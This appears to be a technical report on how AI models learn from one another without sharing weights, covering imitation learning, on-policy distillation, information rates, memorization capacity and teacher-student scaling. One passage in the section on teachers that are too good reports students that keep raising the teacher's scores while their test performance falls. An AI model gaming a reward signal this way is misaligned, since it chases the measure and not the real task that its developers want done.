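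They tested it on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the teacher. The student saw a coarse version of the game image and steered five times a second on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Training on more laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the student, because the human's laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger it almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after 15. With an earlier method, which gradually mixed newly trained students into the teacher's policy, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

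The cause was easier to see in Super Mario Bros. The teacher was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move, while the student saw only features of the game image. The program always jumped well before an obstacle. Students trained on its recordings often got stuck against obstacles because no recording showed how to get free. DAgger added such positions to the training data. It worked slightly better when the teacher controlled Mario some of the time in early rounds, probably because the data otherwise contained too many scenes of Mario stuck.

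The gain was much smaller in a test on handwritten words, where the student read one letter at a time and used its previous guess to help identify the next. Ordinary training reached 83.6% accuracy per letter and DAgger reached 85.5%. Only a small part of the student's input depended on its own earlier choices, so its errors were less likely to compound.

DAgger's guarantee improves on the earlier bound only on the condition that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. It bounds how much worse the student does than the teacher at roughly u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the student itself reaches, and u is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can put things right within a few steps, as when a kart drifts to the edge of the track, u is a small constant and the bound grows only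 in proportion to the length of the task. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, as when the kart drives off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) calls this condition recoverability and gives similar bounds.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Distillation of language models has the same problem as imitation, because each word a model writes becomes part of the context for the next. A student trained on the teacher's texts has never seen an argument that went wrong early on. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the text and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration and compares the methods to learning chess. Training on a teacher's texts is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner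 gets into. Reinforcement learning on results alone is like playing without a coach and finding out only at the end who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each move you make.

Thinking Machines Lab's version has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer, and the system records the probability that the student gave to each word it chose.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer once and computes the probability that it would have given to each of those words.
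3. Each word gets a reward, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes words with a positive reward more likely and words with a negative reward less likely.

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05 / 0.5), or −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.4, the reward is +0.69.

Thinking Machines Lab shows the effect on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the words that began each error in reasoning. The final answer was also wrong, but it received no penalty because it followed predictably from the words before it. A reward based on the result alone would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

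The reward, averaged over the student's own choices, equals −KL(student ‖ teacher). Training on it therefore minimizes KL(student ‖ teacher), called reverse KL, instead of the forward KL in the previous formula. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. The difference matters when the student is too simple to match the teacher. Suppose a teacher driving towards an obstacle swerves left with probability 0.49, swerves right with 0.49, and goes straight on with 0.02. Suppose also that the student can learn only one of two policies. It can give each option a probability of one third, or it can go left with probability 0.96 and give the other two options 0.02 each.

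| Student's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Nearly always left | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favors the policy that covers everything the teacher might do, although it hits the obstacle a third of the time. Reverse KL favors the policy that avoids what the teacher avoids, although it loses one of the teacher's two good options. The direction of KL can be chosen separately from whether the teacher or the student writes the text, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* combines these choices into four methods. Forward KL on the teacher's text is ordinary supervised training, forward KL on the student's text corresponds to DAgger, and reverse KL on the student's text is on-policy distillation. Reverse KL on the teacher's text resembles reinforcement learning from old recordings.

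The four-step version needs only one probability from the teacher for each word, so the student learns that a word was bad but not which word would have been better. Suppose the student gives three candidate words, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, while the teacher gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. If the student writes A, the reward is about −2.5. Song and Zheng report that the update then raises the logits of the other words in proportion to the student's own probabilities. B's logit therefore rises 39 times as much as C's, although the teacher gives C a much higher probability. Using all the teacher's probabilities, or the highest few, avoids this. LMSYS (2026), a research group that publishes open-source software for language models, describes training software that supports both the one-word version and a version with several candidates.

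A related limit is that the student seldom writes a word to which it assigns almost no probability, so the teacher can seldom reward it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains the student on a teacher's texts first and then switches to on-policy distillation. The combination has become common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were all trained with on-policy distillation in the late stages. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) found that training on the student's own text worked better than training on a fixed set of examples when teacher and student were the same size.

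The teacher also has to give good advice about situations it would never have got into itself, which is the recoverability condition again. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematical reasoning in which the more of a solution the student had written, the less accurately the teacher completed it. In another study, the longer a student's faulty beginning, the more the teacher favoured the student's wrong answer. Some researchers therefore train the teacher on the student's unfinished attempts before it starts to teach.

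The methods ask for different things from the teacher:

| Method | Who produces the examples | What the student must see | Are recordings enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | anyone | the teacher's answer | yes |
| Soft labels | anyone | the probability of every possible answer | yes |
| Top K | anyone | the probabilities of the K likeliest answers | yes |
| On-policy distillation, one word | the student | the teacher's probability for each word the student wrote | no |
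| On-policy distillation, several words | the student | the teacher's probabilities for all or the likeliest words | no |
| Learning from demonstrations | the teacher | situations and the teacher's actions | yes |
| DAgger | mostly the student | the teacher's action in situations the student reached | no |

### Learning from descriptions

A sentence can state a rule that would take many examples to show. Suppose device A has learned that a website writes dates with the day first, except on invoices from its American office, where the month comes first. A can give device B both the rule and the exception in one sentence. If B had to learn from examples instead, it could not tell from a date such as 03/04/2026 which order applies. If one page in 500 is an American invoice, B would have to process 500 pages on average to find one, and it might then treat the invoice's date as a mistake.

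The sentence helps only if B already knows what a day, an invoice and an American office are. The two devices can store these concepts in completely different ways, as long as the words refer to the same things for both. If A learned the word "wolf" from pictures that included huskies, B will misapply whatever A tells it about wolves. Devices have to learn these shared meanings from examples, so language reduces the number of examples needed only after a great deal of earlier learning.

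Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Device A may judge a picture to be 12% likely to show a wolf through the combined effect of millions of weights. A could write that wolves have longer legs and narrower chests, which would help B do better than guessing. But no short description would let B reproduce the 12%, or A's judgments of the next thousand pictures.

Song and Zheng describe several ways to train language models with explanations and judgments. A student can train on a teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. A teacher can also compare its own answer with the student's and write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question. The student then earns rewards for meeting the criteria. In a third method, a critic, which can be weaker than the student, comments on the student's work, and training turns the accepted comments into corrections of individual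 words.

The third method, a form of self-distillation, also solves a problem with the written notes in the previous section, which a copy had to reread each time it needed them. One version of the student answers a question without help. A second version, identical except that it can also see a note, a worked solution or some feedback, scores each word of that answer. The first version then trains on those scores, which changes its weights so that it later behaves more as if it could see that extra material. A hardware-bound device has no second copy of itself, but in principle it could play both parts in turn, saving the outputs in between. Researchers developed these methods for digital language models that had already trained on huge amounts of human text, which supplied the shared concepts.

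### What a hardware-bound student needs

Distillation between analog devices requires outputs that can be measured accurately enough. Soft labels need the most accuracy, because much of their value is in small probabilities. An instrument with an error of 0.01 could not distinguish the 0.0008 probability of a car from zero. Reading the logits before the softmax would be better. The logits here range from −2 to 5, so an error of 1% of that range would put the logit for car between −2.07 and −1.93, and its probability at temperature 4 would still be between 0.096 and 0.099. Hard labels, actions and text tolerate much more noise, since the reader only has to identify the answer, movement or letter.

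The student also needs a learning rule that works without an exact model of its own device. It can compare its outputs with the teacher's to see which are too high or too low without knowing anything about the hardware, but it is harder to work out which of its many weights to change. Backpropagation, as the first section explained, cannot do this reliably without a good model of the hardware. The crudest alternative is to nudge one weight, measure whether the outputs have moved closer to the teacher's, and keep the change if they have. This takes every quirk of the device into account, but a device with a million weights would need about a million measurements to try each weight once.

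Forward-only methods are more practical, and researchers have run one on physical hardware. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports experiments with Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains one layer at a time. Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive examples, such as a picture with its correct label, and weakly to negative ones, such as the same picture with a wrong label. On a bear-classification task, the algorithm did about as well as backpropagation and needed about as many programming pulses per memristor. Its disadvantage is that somebody has to construct both kinds of example and run each through the network. A teacher's hard labels could supply these examples directly, but it is less obvious how best to use the finer gradations of a soft label. The task was small, so the result does not contradict Hinton's view that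 backpropagation scales much better.

For each of these channels, the two devices need a common interface but do not have to match inside. Unceta and her co-authors say that the copy they build usually belongs to a different family of models from the original. For distillation, the teacher and student must share the same list of possible answers or the same vocabulary. For imitation, the student must be able to perform the teacher's actions, so a robot with two fingers cannot simply copy one with five. For language, the two must share concepts.

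The channels differ in whether they need a working teacher. Labels, demonstrations and texts can outlive the device that produced them if someone recorded them before it broke. DAgger and on-policy distillation need the teacher throughout training, because its corrections can't be recorded before the student makes the mistakes. A digital teacher can be copied for every student, but a hardware-bound teacher has to correct all its students itself.

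## How large the gap is in bits

Distillation, imitation and language all work without shared weights, but Hinton considers them extremely slow compared with sharing weights. In the podcast interview that CEOInterviews transcribed, he says that copies of a network with a trillion weights exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average their changes. In his lectures, he compares this with about 100 bits in a typical sentence. One exchange between copies would therefore carry about ten billion times as much information as one sentence.

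Hinton has also given much smaller ratios. In the abstract for his June 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol, he wrote that averaging weights makes digital AI "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. As in his 2023 abstract, he linked this to chatbots knowing thousands of times more than any one person. These figures may be consistent with the ratio of ten billion, because all three measure different things.

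### What "bandwidth" can mean

Hinton's contrast is mainly about channel capacity, the most bits per second that a channel can carry, whether or not they are useful. *Modern GLOM*, a 2026 paper on computer vision, follows him in describing weight sharing as a much higher-bandwidth way to exchange information than distillation. That is true of capacity, but capacity alone doesn't show how much a student learns.

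A second quantity is new information, the part of a message that the student could not have predicted. A word the student gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a word it gave a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. If a teacher sends the same label a thousand times, it uses a thousand times as much capacity as sending it once, but only the first copy contains anything new.

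Finally, bandwidth can mean how much ability the student gains per second or per unit of energy. New information does not always increase ability. A page of random digits is all new information, because no reader can predict them, but reading it makes nobody more capable.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the six million cone cells in a human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, while a typist copying a manuscript uses about 10. The paper also discusses experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' eyes took in an enormous amount of data, but it differed from ordinary scenes mainly because the edges covered only about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. A kitten that learned this perfectly would gain log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information.

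*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for brain implants. More electrodes record more signals, but the user does not form intentions any faster, so Jiang expects diminishing returns. Copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would not immediately transfer the skill, because the activity would also have to fit the other person's hands, muscles and earlier experience. Weights copied from one hardware-bound AI to another have much the same problem.

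### How fast people share information

Researchers have measured the human side of Hinton's comparison in several ways. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages, each reading aloud 15 texts with similar content in every language. They calculated the information rate by multiplying syllables per second, leaving out longer pauses, by the number of bits a syllable carries, given the syllable before it in the same word. They estimated the bits per syllable from separate collections of written text.

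The CNRS press release *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that 5 bits per syllable corresponds to guessing among 32 possible syllables, and 8 bits to guessing among 256. Basque carries about 4.8 bits per syllable and Vietnamese about 8. Speakers of dense languages tend to speak more slowly, so languages differ less in bits per second than in bits per syllable or syllables per second. The average rate was 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

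That figure ignores most of the context a listener has. For example, almost anyone can predict the word after "happy birthday to". Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used language models to estimate how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations, and got about 13 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares the two results and attributes the first to the level of sounds and the second to the level of words. The word level seems the better guide for teaching, since a student mostly needs to know what the teacher said, not how it sounded.

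Zheng and Meister find similar rates in activities other than speech. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is predictable enough that each character carries about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A competitor who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second. They conclude that people generally act, perceive and think at around 10 bits per second.

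The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the evidence on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). This caveat matters for a robot that learns by watching, but less for Hinton's comparison, which is about sentences.

Hinton's figure of 100 bits fits these results well. A 20-word sentence has about 100 characters, which makes about 100 bits at 1 bit each. At a comfortable 160 words a minute, it takes 7.5 seconds to say, or 13 bits per second, the same as Bergey and DeDeo's estimate for conversation. His figure therefore already excludes redundancy, the predictable part of a message. A computer would normally store the same sentence in about 800 bits. The trillion bits for digital copies have not been corrected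 for redundancy, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to people.

### Moving a trillion bits

The table below shows how long different channels would take to carry a trillion bits. The times were calculated for this report. The speech rate used is a measured one, and the other speeds are assumptions.

| Channel | Rate in bits per second | Time for a trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech at the measured average | 39 | about 810 years |
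| Speech at a generous rate | 100 | about 317 years |
| Text that a machine reads at a million tokens per second | 16.6 million | about 17 hours |
| Soft labels for the 20 likeliest tokens, at the same speed | 660 million | about 25 minutes |
| Weight changes over a fast link, at 1 bit per weight | 100 billion | 10 seconds |
| All trillion weights over the same link, at 16 bits each | 100 billion | 160 seconds |

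The last row comes to 16 trillion bits because engineers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. The text row is based on a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. For a soft label, the teacher has to send 17 bits to identify each token and, say, 16 bits for its probability, which is 33 bits for one token and 660 for 20.

A single student reading a million tokens per second, which is fast, would need about 174 days to read 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train a recent 8-billion-weight model. Data centers reach such speeds by dividing the text among many copies of a model, which a hardware-bound student cannot do. At 1,000 tokens per second, a student would need almost two years for the text in the table and 17.5 days for the soft labels.

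### How much of this is new to the student

Most of the bits in the text and soft-label rows are not new information to the student, because a student that already knows some English can predict much of what it reads. The small DiLoCo model from the second section reached a perplexity of about 15, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Each token therefore gave it log₂(15), or 3.9 bits, of new information instead of 16.6. At a million tokens per second, that student would need about three days, not 17 hours, to receive a trillion bits of new information. A better student would predict more of the text and need longer.

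Soft labels contain even more redundancy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style review, points out that a teacher's full set of probabilities holds more useful information than its final answer. The message is 40 times as long, but that doesn't make it 40 times as useful. If the student already has the same 20 words at the top of its list, the 340 bits that identify those words are redundant. Only the differences between the student's probabilities and the teacher's are new, and these shrink as the student improves.

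Weights also hold much less than their size suggests. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much they hold by training language models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorized them. If a string contains 1,000 random bits, and the trained model predicts it so well that 200 more bits are enough to reconstruct it, the model holds 800 bits about that string. They added up these amounts over all the strings and enlarged the collection until the total stopped growing.

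On average, the models stored 3.51 bits per weight when each weight took up 16 bits, and 3.83 when it took up 32. Doubling the size of the file therefore raised the model's capacity by only 9%. The models in that comparison had at most about 7 million weights, so applying the result to a model with a trillion is a large extrapolation.

Other estimates are mostly lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and reports 2 bits per weight for one model as a lower bound. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with small networks and random labels, and found 0.78 bits per weight. The result evidently depends on the model, the material and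 the length of training.

If these figures held at a larger scale, a network with a trillion weights could hold about 0.8 to 3.8 trillion bits, compared with 16 trillion in its file. So Hinton's "of the order of a trillion bits" is a fair estimate of everything such a network could memorize. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a network would need about a trillion weights to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through them.

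Zheng and Meister find an even larger surplus in the human brain. They estimate that its connections could store about 50 terabytes, but a person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Acquiring a trillion bits would take about 30 such lifetimes.

### What an exchange of weight changes adds

A single exchange between digital copies carries much less than a trillion bits of new information. The copies begin each round with identical weights, so a copy's changes depend only on the data it has processed since then, apart from random choices in training, which can be set in advance for all copies. The changes therefore cannot contain more information than the data. If a copy has processed a million tokens since the last exchange, its changes contain at most 16.6 million bits of new information, about 1/60,000 of a trillion. For a student whose average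 surprisal is 3.9 bits per token, the limit is about 4 million bits.

This helps explain why engineers can compress the messages so heavily. Covenant-72B's compressed messages used about 0.22 bits per weight. At that rate, each message for a model with a trillion weights would be about 220 billion bits.

In principle, the copies could send one another the text instead, and each could work out the same changes from it. This would need far less communication capacity, but every copy would have to process all the text. The main benefit of sending weight changes is that the receiving copies do not have to repeat that computation.

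Suppose 1,000 copies each process a million tokens, which takes one second at the speed in the table. They then average their weight changes, so each benefits from a billion tokens. If 1,000 hardware-bound devices instead sent one another the same text, or soft labels for it, each would have to process all billion tokens itself and compute its own weight changes. That would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A faster link would not help, because the devices would spend that time computing.

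The factor of 1,000 is an upper limit for two reasons. Averaging is not perfectly efficient, as the diminishing returns from adding copies showed, and a good teacher would not pass on everything it had read. The teaching ratio measures how much a teacher can save its student. It is the resources needed to learn something from a teacher divided by those needed to learn it from raw experience. But the gap grows with the number of devices, from at most a factor of two for two devices that teach each other to what could be far more than 1,000 for a million devices.

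### What a short message can do

A student can sometimes learn something important from very few bits. Zheng and Meister give the example of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer provides at most 1 bit, but 20 answers are enough to pick out one thing from about a million. Likewise, a teacher could use 20 bits to tell a student that has mastered a million procedures which one to use.

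Jiang gives the same explanation for how people manage with such a slow channel. Two speakers share a language, earlier conversations and the situation they are in, so a few words can call up a large amount of knowledge that the listener already has. For example, the rule about dates in the previous section, "The month comes first on American invoices", has 42 characters and so carries roughly 42 bits, but it can save a device a search through hundreds of pages.

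A short message can also describe what a large network does, if the network does something simple. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) studies networks that have in effect learned a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Suppose the tree reaches a yes-or-no verdict after three yes-or-no questions. It then has seven questions and eight verdicts in total. If each question is about one of 100 features, identifying it takes 6.6 bits, and each verdict takes one bit, so the whole tree takes about 55 bits. A network with a million weights that computes the same tree takes 16 million bits at 16 bits per weight.

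The paper provides an efficient algorithm for turning such a network into an explicit tree, and argues more generally that distillation may be feasible with little data and computation. The algorithm relies on the structure of the trained weights, so it would work on a hardware-bound teacher only if somebody could read out the device's settings and knew what they did. A student that saw only the teacher's outputs would have to discover the tree's questions by trying different inputs. Nobody knows how much of a language model's ability has such a short description.

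### Where most of the gap comes from

In the table, the link between digital copies is a billion times faster than speech at 100 bits per second. Machine-read text is about 166,000 times faster than speech, and the link is about 6,000 times faster than text. Soft labels are about 6.6 million times faster than speech, and the link is about 150 times faster than soft labels. Measured by ratio, two machines that learn from each other's outputs are therefore much closer in capacity to weight-sharing copies than to two people talking.

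Whether the step from speech to distillation is larger than the step from distillation to the link depends on how fast the student processes tokens. It is larger above about 5,000 tokens per second with soft labels, and above about 190,000 with plain text. The Taalas chip from the first section writes about 17,000 tokens per second, but it cannot learn. The analog devices in the experiments described so far learned only small tasks, so it is unclear whether a hardware-bound language model would be above or below these thresholds.

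Correcting for redundancy narrows the gap. If a copy's trillion-bit message contains at most 16.6 million bits of new information, a student that reads a million tokens per second could receive the underlying text in one second. Each hardware-bound device would still have to learn from that text separately, so with 1,000 of them the gap would be closer to a factor of 1,000 in computing time than to Hinton's ten billion in bits.

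## How much knowledge survives the transfer

Distillation can succeed in two senses. The student can become good at the task, or it can learn to give the same answers as its teacher, mistakes included. Researchers call the closeness of this match fidelity. Suppose a teacher and a student each label 70 of 100 pictures correctly. They might agree on all 100, or on only 40 if each gets right the 30 that the other gets wrong. If a hardware-bound device is about to break, the student's accuracy shows whether the owner will have a working replacement, and its fidelity shows how much of what the device learned will survive.

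### Good students that do not match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity, or how closely a student matches its teacher, separately from accuracy. In an easy first case, a small network learned to read handwritten digits from only 200 examples and reached about 85% accuracy. A second network of the same design then trained on the first one's soft labels for up to 758,000 pictures of handwritten characters. It agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of the test pictures, so it had learned the teacher's errors too.

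Fidelity was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When a 56-layer teacher trained a student of the same design, the student agreed with it on fewer than 80% of new pictures, even with 50,000 computer-generated images added to the training set. With a group of five such networks as the teacher, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement.

Two networks that are usually right will usually agree, so even the 86% overstates what the teaching achieved. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher, and these often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

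The student often had exactly the teacher's design, so it was large enough to match the teacher. Other types of network, a larger set of photographs and a test on film reviews gave similar results. Training on more pictures raised the student's agreement with the teacher on test pictures but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training pictures. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the training procedure fails to find weights that match the teacher, even when they exist. In a simplified experiment, a 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same design on 79% of its training pictures after 300 passes through them, and on only 83% after 5,000.

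The one remedy was to start the student from a blend of 37.5% of the teacher's finished weights and 62.5% random ones, which brought agreement to nearly 100%. A blend with 25% of the teacher's weights was not enough. A hardware-bound student cannot start this way, because that would require copying the teacher's weights. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made almost no difference (77.1% agreement, against 77.2% without). Distillation therefore did not need the common starting point that averaging depends on.

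These experiments used small image classifiers and are five years old. Later research on language models mostly measures how well the student performs rather than how closely it matches the teacher.

### How many examples a student needs

Thinking Machines Lab trained an unfinished language model with 8 billion weights on answers that a 32-billion-weight model had written to 400,000 prompts. The smaller model then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Extrapolating the trend, the company estimates that the smaller model would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70% this way. With on-policy distillation, it reached 70% after about 77,000 further prompts, with four attempts at each. This took a ninth of the computation of the 2-million-prompt route, or a thirtieth counting the computation used to write the teacher's answers.

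The comparison relies on an extrapolation, and the contest has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is only three problems. The teacher in the second stage was also closely related to the student, since it was the finished version of the same 8-billion-weight model. A hardware-bound student with its own wiring would have no such teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab also reproduces figures from the Qwen3 developers that allow a rough estimate of the teaching ratio. Their student scored 55.0% before this stage. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. If reinforcement learning counts as learning from raw experience, the teaching ratio at this stage was about 0.1. The true ratio was somewhat lower, because the distilled student also scored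 higher.

On-policy distillation normally needs a working teacher throughout training, but *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) describes a version that needs the teacher only once. The student answers all the questions before training, and the teacher scores the answers in one batch. The student then trains on the stored scores. This often produced a better student than scoring answers live during training, and otherwise came within 0.1% to 2.6% of it. Live scoring was worthwhile only if teacher and student already tended to rank the same words highest. Two differently built devices would probably rank words less alike, so the stored version may suit them better. The stored scores would also still be available if the teacher broke.

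The student may not need scores for every word either. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) argues that some positions in a text give a more reliable training signal than others, and in favorable cases, as the title says, 1% of them can be enough. Sending scores for only those positions could reduce the traffic by up to a factor of 100, although the teacher would probably still have to process the whole text.

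Teachers help much less in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge from large amounts of text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English text, and compared the students with untaught models of the same size. The students did better when text was limited, but the untaught models always overtook them with enough text. This is because ordinary training can find the best model of a given size, while a teacher holds its student back unless it suits the student ideally. The teaching ratio for general knowledge is therefore below 1 for a beginner and rises above 1 as the student reads more.

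The computation needed to train the teacher also matters. If developers have to train a teacher for only one student, they get a better model by using all the computation for ordinary training. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or will have many students. A hardware-bound teacher with years of experience would meet the first condition.

### When the teacher is too good

Busbridge and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a student's loss, here the cross-entropy on real text, to within about 1%. In outline it is:

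student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation gap

The imitation gap shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more tokens. It grows as the teacher becomes more capable relative to the student. A better teacher has a lower loss, but beyond a certain point the gap grows by more than the teacher's loss falls. The teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on affected the student only through the teacher's own loss.

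Song and Zheng caution that this equation describes pretraining on a fixed collection of text, whereas in on-policy distillation the training text changes as the student learns.

A larger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained expert models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights by reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems. Each expert then taught students of all five sizes, and the students were tested on 6,300 other problems. The smallest student scored 40.8% with the 3-billion-weight teacher, 39.0% with the 7-billion one and 37.7% with the 14-billion one. Larger students did benefit from larger teachers. The 14-billion-weight student scored 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest.

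*CAST* (2026), which develops a method for distilling between models with different vocabularies, reports the same pattern in scores averaged over six tests. A student with 1.7 billion weights scored 45.1 without a teacher, 48.7 with a teacher of 8 billion weights and 48.1 with one of 30 billion. A student with 4 billion weights scored 62.4 without a teacher and gained nothing from the smaller one (62.3), but reached 64.6 with the larger one.

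In the experiments of Bao and colleagues, transfer worked best between models of the same size. At all five sizes, a student taught by a model of its own size came within half a point of a model trained directly by reinforcement learning, and at three sizes it did better. The skill transferred almost completely through outputs alone. But each student started from the same weights its teacher had before becoming an expert, so the two had far more in common than two hardware-bound devices would.

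### Students that beat their teachers

Stanton and colleagues point out that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not surpass it. Their 56-layer student was more accurate than a teacher of the same design when it had relatively few pictures to train on. Extra pictures made it match the teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was more accurate than any single network, a closer match came with slightly higher accuracy.

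In the mathematics experiments, every student that was larger than its teacher surpassed it. The smallest teacher scored 39.8%, but its students of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights reached 61.4%, 72.7% and 77.7%. The students already had most of this ability before distillation. When Bao and colleagues trained the largest student on the small teacher's written answers instead, its score fell by 32 points, to about the teacher's level. That student must therefore have started at roughly 72%, and on-policy distillation added about six points.

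When the largest student learned only from the small expert's written answers, its best score was 28.4 points lower than with on-policy distillation. When the teacher and student were the same size, the difference was less than a point. A small teacher can usefully mark a stronger student's work, but a student that copies the small teacher's solutions also copies their weaknesses.

Bao and colleagues summarize their results in a formula for the student's error, the share of test problems it gets wrong at its best:

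student's error = 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

S and T are the sizes of the student and the teacher in billions of weights, with T set equal to S when the teacher is larger. If a 1.5-billion-weight teacher gets 36.4% of the problems wrong, its 7-billion-weight student should have an error of 0.97 × 0.56 × 1.12 × 0.38, or about 23%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. Halving the teacher's error nearly halves the student's, and doubling the student's size cuts its error by about a fifth.

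Oddly, under the formula, a small teacher is better than a large one with the same score. To test this, Bao and colleagues stopped training a 3-billion-weight teacher early, when it scored 66.0%, and compared it with a fully trained 1.5-billion-weight teacher that scored 63.6%. The larger teacher's student scored only 73.8%, while the smaller teacher's student scored 77.5%. A plausible reason is that the larger teacher's score came more from general ability, which the student already had, and less from what it had learned through reinforcement learning.

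Training can also go on too long. In some runs the student's test score peaked and then fell, and in every such run the scores the teacher gave it kept rising. The student was learning to earn higher scores from the teacher in ways that no longer helped it solve problems.

### Chains of teachers

Hardware-bound knowledge would last only if it passed from device to device, so losses along a chain matter more for it than for digital models, whose owners can keep the original file. Bao and colleagues tested chains in which the smallest expert taught a larger student, that student taught a still larger one, and so on. They used ordinary on-policy distillation and a variant, Delta-OPD, that rewards the student for moving in the same direction the teacher moved during expert training. The table shows the students' best scores in percent.

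| Student's size | Ordinary, taught by the expert | Ordinary, through a chain | Delta-OPD, taught by the expert | Delta-OPD, through a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 7 billion | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| 14 billion | 77.7 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Each result comes from a single run, so a one-point difference means little. But all eight chains scored below direct teaching, and longer chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones. The intermediate student with 1.5 billion weights reached 53.0%, well above the expert's 39.8%, but the student it taught did worse than one taught by the expert. Bao and colleagues suggest that each link passes on only some of the features the expert learned. They also note an earlier study of chess puzzles in which teaching in stages worked better than teaching in one step, so the loss may depend on the task.

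The students in these chains were larger at each step, which probably hid some of the loss. A series of equally large devices, each replacing the last, would not have that growth to compensate. If each student agreed with its teacher on 86% of cases, the best figure on CIFAR-100, and later students never restored an answer that an earlier one had changed, the fifth student would agree with the original on only 47% of cases (0.86⁵). Its accuracy need not fall as far, because some of the changes would be corrections and each device could also learn directly from the world.

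Delta-OPD gave better results here but is less suitable for hardware-bound devices. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability the expert teacher gives to a word minus the logarithm of the probability given by the same teacher before it became an expert. Developers therefore need both versions of the teacher. A hardware-bound device overwrites its earlier settings as it learns, so the earlier version is no longer available to score the student's new text.

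### What the questions never reach

A student learns the teacher's behavior only on the inputs it receives. Suppose a teacher has a skill that matters in one question out of 100,000, and developers draw the questions at random. In a sample of 77,000 questions, the number Thinking Machines Lab used for on-policy distillation, the skill has a 46% chance of never coming up. In a sample of 400,000 it would come up about four times on average, which is probably too few for the student to learn anything difficult. The loss would hardly change an average test score. Asking more questions does not help with abilities that the teacher has but does not show.

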